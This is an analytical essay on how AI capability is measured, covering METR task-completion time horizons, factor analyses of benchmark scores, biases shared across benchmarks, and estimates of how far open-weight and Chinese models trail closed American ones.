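Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time would look for the point where the curve crosses 80%:

12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, however long the agent works, and the agent's chance of success on any one of them may be well above or below even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and never solved another third. The people METR timed were new to each project, so METR recommends reading a two-hour task as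 two hours of work for a new hire.

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra (2026) had predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 contains all three of Cotra's figures.

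Kinniment and colleagues updated the estimates in November 2026. Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and secondhand, but they fit the earlier estimate, since a 12-hour horizon in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours by September. According to Cotra, the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025.

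### Running short of long tasks

Opus 4.6's interval is so wide largely because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. No task took more than 30 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

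When a model passes most of the tasks, its horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator fits the curve. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

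A few tasks can also change a model's estimated horizon substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on several public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

The measured times for humans to complete the tasks are another source of error. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

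If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles too, and the growth rate from one model to the next stays the same. The measured pace of progress is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. However, METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

Equal growth in the horizon doesn't necessarily mean equal growth in ability, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

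### Is there one general ability?

Researchers can test the assumption of one main ability by checking whether models that do well on one test also do well on the others. The usual tool is factor analysis, which psychologists use to study intelligence:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, or factors. L shows how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test. If one factor accounts for most of what the scores have in common, summarizing them with a single number loses little information.

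*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as logic, sarcasm and counting objects. It also reviews three earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues.

| Study | Models | Share of variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
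| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | About 80% |
| Kearns, standard model | 4,395 | 72% |
| Kearns, new model | 4,395 | 41% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because some cover all the variation in scores and others only the part that the tests have in common. Ilić and Gignac first tried to group the tests by the human abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. That counts against Freiesleben's proposal to start from the same theory.

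Kearns suspects that the large general factor is mostly model size in disguise. Computer scientists have found that scores rise with size along an S-shaped curve, known as a scaling law, but it ignores the errors of individual tests. Factor analysis allows for those errors but ignores size. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines them:

f = w ln n + ε

x′ = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters in the model, w is how much each ability grows with size, and ε is the part that size doesn't explain. The scores x′ are the original scores adjusted for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve.

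In this version, three factors, at 41%, 36% and 14%, replaced the 72% factor. The first involves simple counting and parsing. The second combines reasoning with skills such as detecting sarcasm. The third, which appears mostly in the largest models, involves keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that differences in model size created the illusion of a general factor.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also ran the analysis with the adjusted scores but without size, and the three factors came out almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So adjusting the scores, rather than adding size, probably broke up the general factor. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that did well on one task still tended to do well on others. Kearns's model also allows the three factors to correlate, so a general ability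 could still lie behind them.

Kearns then used each method to predict the best scores on a task left out of the data used to fit it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for size alone. The new model beat Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

None of Kearns's tasks involves writing software, so this evidence says little directly about coding. It also comes from a population that ranges from tiny models to very large ones, which makes any general factor look stronger. Suppose a score is the sum of a general ability and a test-specific part, and that the specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability varies by 20 points across a broad sample, the correlation between two tests is

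20² / (20² + 5²) ≈ 0.94

Among frontier models, general ability might vary by only 5 points, and the correlation would be

5² / (5² + 5²) = 0.5

One factor can therefore explain nearly all the differences between small and large models but predict poorly which of two leading models is better at a particular job.

Coding results from leading models fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol came within two points of the best score on DeepSWE but finished last of eight on the much smaller Real-SWE. On Senior SWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon's large lead over GPT-5.6 Terra almost disappeared once the code also had to be well designed. If even coding is more than one ability, an index that also includes science and office work can hide differences that matter to a software company.

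### The errors that averaging leaves in place

More tests reduce an error only if the error differs from test to test. Suppose a model's score on test i is its true level T, plus a bias b that affects every test, plus a random error eᵢ. The average over n tests is

T + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

Averaging benchmark scores reduces random error but not a bias the benchmarks share. If the random error on each test is typically 6 points, averaging nine tests reduces it to 2 points and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.6, while a shared bias of 5 points stays at 5. Adding tests therefore produces a narrower interval around the wrong value. Fitting an ability scale or a time horizon doesn't remove the bias, because both use the same scores.

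Averaging similar benchmarks doesn't correct the ranking if their shared bias differs between models. If practice on this style of task adds 8 points to one developer's scores and 3 to another's, the first gains a false advantage of 5 points, however many similar tests the evaluator adds.

*How to game the METR plot* describes how this could affect the time horizon. When it was written, only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range that mattered for the best models, and most involved cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which AI companies were already training their models. The companies' ordinary commercial priorities would be enough to make horizons rise faster than ability at other work, and the author doesn't accuse them of targeting the chart.

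Two benchmarks that together make up 25% of the Intelligence Index overlap. Terminal-Bench counts towards coding and Terminal-Bench-Science towards science, but both require a model to work through a command line. Anything that helps or hinders a model in doing so, including the harness, therefore affects its score in both categories. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which limits the effect of any one grader favouring models from its own company. If all three give higher grades to long, confident reports, dividing the grading will not correct for that.

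The best way to expose a bias that benchmarks share is to add a test without it. Most coding benchmarks have clear goals and automatic grading, so the useful additions are tasks that require judgment. METR's November update includes some of these tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations they produced useful.

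## How far apart are open and closed models, and American and Chinese ones?

An error that several benchmarks share can mislead readers even more when they compare groups of models, because it can favour every model in a group. In 2026, estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones ranged from about two to ten months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and nearly all the leading closed ones are American, so people often quote the same figures as the gap between the two countries.

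### Points and months

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its combined scale of ability, and by four months. The gap in months is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at 7 points and three months.

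The gap in ECI points and the lag in time can move differently. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The best public closed model that day was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so the gap was about 6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass 151.6, on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 159.4. The gap grew to almost 8 points, but the lag grew by only three days.

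A lag in months can also look more exact than it is. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true value were at the bottom, GPT-5 had already passed it more than eight months earlier. If it were at the top, no public model had reached it yet, and the lag would be zero. (This treats the other models' scores as exact.)

The two measures are linked by the pace of progress:

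lag in months ≈ gap in points / points the frontier gains per month

Epoch AI's figures imply that scores rise by about 2 points a month. If that pace doubled and open-weight models stayed 8 points behind, their lag would fall from four months to two, but they would be no closer in score. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that open models are catching up, especially in a year when closed models may have been improving faster than before.

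### From two months to ten

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap in overall ability. It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which compares models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. On that date, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

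The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model had improved on it before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would have reached about 195 days before falling to 64. The average lag over that period would have been nearly five months, although each model was only two or three months behind at release. The lag at release also varies between models. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

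The choice of tests matters at least as much. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it performed closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI (2026) had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them after seeing the results.

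In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese open-weight model as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2. The gap for DeepSeek was eight months. Part of the difference may be real progress, but CAISI had also changed some of its benchmarks.

A comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 measured how long open models took to match closed ones. It used score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold to when an open model did. The lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

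That difference would appear if developers of open models tuned them more to public tests, but it could have other causes. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private, so the private group also covers different abilities from the public one. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some closed developers had also seen parts of the "private" tests, which would make the open models' lag look longer.

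The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
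| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| The same comparison | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, one index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

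These figures mostly don't contradict one another, since they describe different models, dates and tests. Even two indexes from one company can give conflicting results. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index when it became available in October (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Because Fable 5.1 scored lower than Kimi on that index, Raschka would have to start counting the time from a different model.

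### The gap on coding tests

Some coding tests show no clear gap. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard run by Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 had 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had 96.4%. The difference is three tasks out of 500, well within chance. DeepSeek's model solved all 45 tasks that annotators had expected to take an engineer more than an hour, while Opus 5 missed four. DeepSeek's model also cost $0.10 per task, compared with $1.29 for Opus 5.

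But a test this close to saturation can't show much of a gap even if there is one. Suppose an open model is 8 points less able than a closed one in the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with an illustrative slope of 0.1. The open model scores about 31% on a test where the closed model scores 50%, and about 94% on an easier test where the closed model scores 97%. Vals AI has since stopped running new models on the benchmark.

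Open models nearly always catch up on an old test eventually. SemiAnalysis therefore argues that each benchmark belongs to an era, and compares models one era at a time. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a scale where the era's best result counts as 100. OpenAI had by then moved on to its o1 reasoning models, so the result did not show that open models had caught up with the frontier.

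Private tests can show a much larger gap. CAISI's unpublished PortBench benchmark tests whether agents can rewrite command-line programs in another language. The SWE-bench Verified scores in the table below are also CAISI's, and are lower than other evaluators' partly because of its token limits.

| Model | Type | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | American, closed | 81% | 78% |
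| Claude Opus 4.8 | American, closed | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | American, closed | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese, open | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | American, closed | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are both closed American models, yet Opus 4.8 leads on the public test and trails by 17 points on the private one. A large difference between two benchmarks doesn't prove that anyone tuned a model to the public one.

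Senior SWE-Bench, which also grades code quality, gives a result in between. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that three closed models tied at 34.7% in July. The best open models were MiniMax M3, at 21.1%, and Kimi K3, at 20.2%. Both beat Claude Opus 4.7, which had come out about three months earlier, in April. But GPT-5.5, released only a week after Opus 4.7, scored 29.5%, about 9 points more than Kimi K3.

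Cost could matter more to a buyer than the lag. Output cost an average of $0.09 per task for MiniMax M3 and $2.53 for Opus 4.7.

### Why does the gap widen on some tests?

Cognition ran the same eight models on two versions of FrontierCode, which grades whether a maintainer would merge the code. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10.4 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on version 2.0. The wider gap does not necessarily mean that the harder test exposed a weakness of open models.

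However, Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon, a closed American model, also grew, from 7.1 points to 19.2. A simple check is to draw a straight line through the results for Opus and Gemini and use it to predict the others:

score on 2.0 = 26.3 + 2.7 × (score on 1.1 − 47.5)

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | Used for the line |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
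| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 33.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | Used for the line |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 16.6% |

The line comes from two closed American models, yet it predicts Kimi K3's score almost exactly and predicts a slightly lower score than DeepSeek's model got. Kimi K3 therefore lost about as much as a closed model with the same starting score would have. The new version spread all the models' scores further apart, and Kimi K3 started near the bottom. With so few models and so much noise in each score, some of the close fit must be due to luck, but there is no sign here of a special penalty for open models.

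The one clear exception is SWE-2, Cognition's own closed model, which scored 9 points below the line. Cognition may have tuned the model, deliberately or not, to the kind of work in version 1.1, or the model may just be worse at large changes. The results are consistent with either explanation.

It is still plausible that some open models were tuned to public tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American companies, partly because keeping up with the frontier helps them raise money. This is informed opinion, and "slightly" seems about right given the evidence. If tuning were the main cause of the gap on PortBench, GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model with a similar SWE-bench Verified score, should have done better there than the two Chinese models, but it did not. One small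 model doesn't settle the question, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score also fell 16 points on altered DeepSWE tasks, which suggests that familiarity with the original tasks helped it, although there are no matching figures for closed models.

Interconnects also argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well. If so, an open model could be close to closed models on familiar tasks but far behind on others. Results from hacking tests in July fit this pattern. Kimi K3 was only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, but it scored 32.2% on a test of writing attack code, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

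In the joint evaluation behind those figures (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target on 41 tasks that involved known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The Decoder connects the uneven results to an allegation that Moonshot used distillation, training a model on another model's answers. A model trained that way might learn little about hacking if the original refused to discuss it. This explanation is speculative, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's much higher hacking score three months later suggests that the weakness didn't last.

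The best general explanation, at least for coding, seems to be that harder tests spread models apart. A small gap on an easy test can therefore hide a real difference in ability. Kimi K3 was behind Opus 5.5 on both versions of FrontierCode, and version 2.0 showed the size of the gap more clearly.

### Open, or Chinese?

Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's service from 23 October until 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. Artificial Analysis listed it as proprietary at first. On Raschka's measure, it was 52 days behind as a closed Chinese model and 64 days behind as an open one. The 12-day difference comes only from the release dates, because publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers.

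To separate country from release type, one needs all four combinations. Epoch AI's table has them for the summer of 2025.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | GPT-5: 150.0 | gpt-oss-120b: 140.8 |
| Chinese | Qwen3-Max: 144.9 | Qwen3-235B-A22B: 145.8 |

The two American models came from OpenAI and appeared two days apart. The open one was 9 points behind, but it was also a much smaller project. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computing power to train. The two Chinese models both came from Alibaba, and keeping the weights private gave Qwen3-Max no visible advantage. (Its interval runs from 139.8 to 159.4, so it could have been considerably better than its score suggests.)

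The pattern was similar in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, slightly below Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released the same day. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 72.8%, and the small, open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B scored 70.0%. So the best Chinese models, both open and closed, were well behind the American frontier.

Alibaba may since have narrowed the gap. It launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights and claimed that the model rivals those from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This claim is weak evidence until someone outside Alibaba tests the model, because DeepSeek's model looked six months more advanced on the tests DeepSeek chose in April than on CAISI's.

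American open-weight models have been further behind than Chinese ones. In a November 2026 report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two committees concluded that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. They also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The report is a political case for restrictions on Chinese models, but other evidence supports its point about American open models. Cognition, for instance, saw even more room for improvement in Western open models than in open models generally.

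Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a much stronger American model, 11 days after the House report. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. That matched a closed model from 9 June, so Ergo was 175 days behind closed models at release. Raschka concludes that the leading American and Chinese open-weight models are about three months apart.

European open models were behind as well, judging by one test. France's Mistral released Mistral Large 3 and Devstral 2, a coding model, in December 2025. They scored 41.4% and 62.8% on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard run by Vals AI. DeepSeek V3.2, from the same month, scored 67.6%.

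The gap between the leading Chinese and American models therefore seems to be mostly due to country and rather little to release type. The American companies with the best models have mostly kept them closed and published smaller ones. Without the Chinese models, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison would lag by 177 days instead of 93. Including closed Chinese models would probably not change the gap between the countries much, unless Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba says.

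### How far can CAISI's results be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US government, which treats AI as a competition with China, so a finding that America is well ahead suits CAISI's sponsors. NIST describes CAISI as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Its job also includes looking for security weaknesses and foreign influence in them.

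The lag CAISI reports also combines the gap between countries with the gap between open and closed models. The models it has singled out as leading Chinese ones, from Kimi K2 Thinking in the evaluation by CAISI (2025) to DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, all had open weights. Its reports don't show how a closed Chinese model would do.

There are still good reasons to take the results seriously. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend, and reproduced some of the developers' scores to check for mistakes. It also reports results that favour the Chinese models. GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

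Outsiders can't check PortBench, which produces some of the largest gaps, and that weakens the comparison. The overall gap also depends on how the subjects are weighted. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. The two models were nearly level in mathematics, so a score that weighted mathematics heavily would show a much smaller gap.

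AISI's separate tests give some outside support. On narrow hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. On long simulated attacks, AISI found a lag of almost seven months, though it treats this as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. AISI's findings are not fully independent of CAISI's, because Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together. AISI also says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did little to adapt the tests to them.

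### When developers hold something back

Some of a measured gap comes from developers' choices about what a model should be able to do. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%. Using the 81% to measure how far Moonshot's methods lag behind American ones would overstate the lag, because the company could have released a model that scored higher.

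The model did well even with the material removed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes three new simulated networks on which the two models did about equally well. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag was between four and five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

American companies restrict abilities differently, by putting filters around the finished model. CAISI tested closed American models with those filters off, which is the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but ordinary customers get the filtered version. For hacking tasks that the filters block, an open-weight model could therefore be more capable in practice than a closed model that scores higher in CAISI's tests.

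Companies also have models they haven't released. Raschka's clock starts when a closed model becomes public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag between the laboratories themselves would be

public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

where each delay is the time between reaching a score and releasing the model. Suppose Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 60 days and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30. The public lag of 64 days would then correspond to a real one of 94. If Anthropic kept its next model private for longer, the public gap would look smaller while the private one grew.

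Comparing only generally available models can understate the lead of closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the public got a model of the same class two months later. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview and included it in the GLM-5.2 assessment. On the test of writing attack code, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the table, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview.

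Outside evaluators rarely get that kind of access in time to publish a comparison. The cryptography results that prompted Raschka's post included work by an internal Claude model, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Raschka's chart omits that model, along with any models that Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba have finished but not released.
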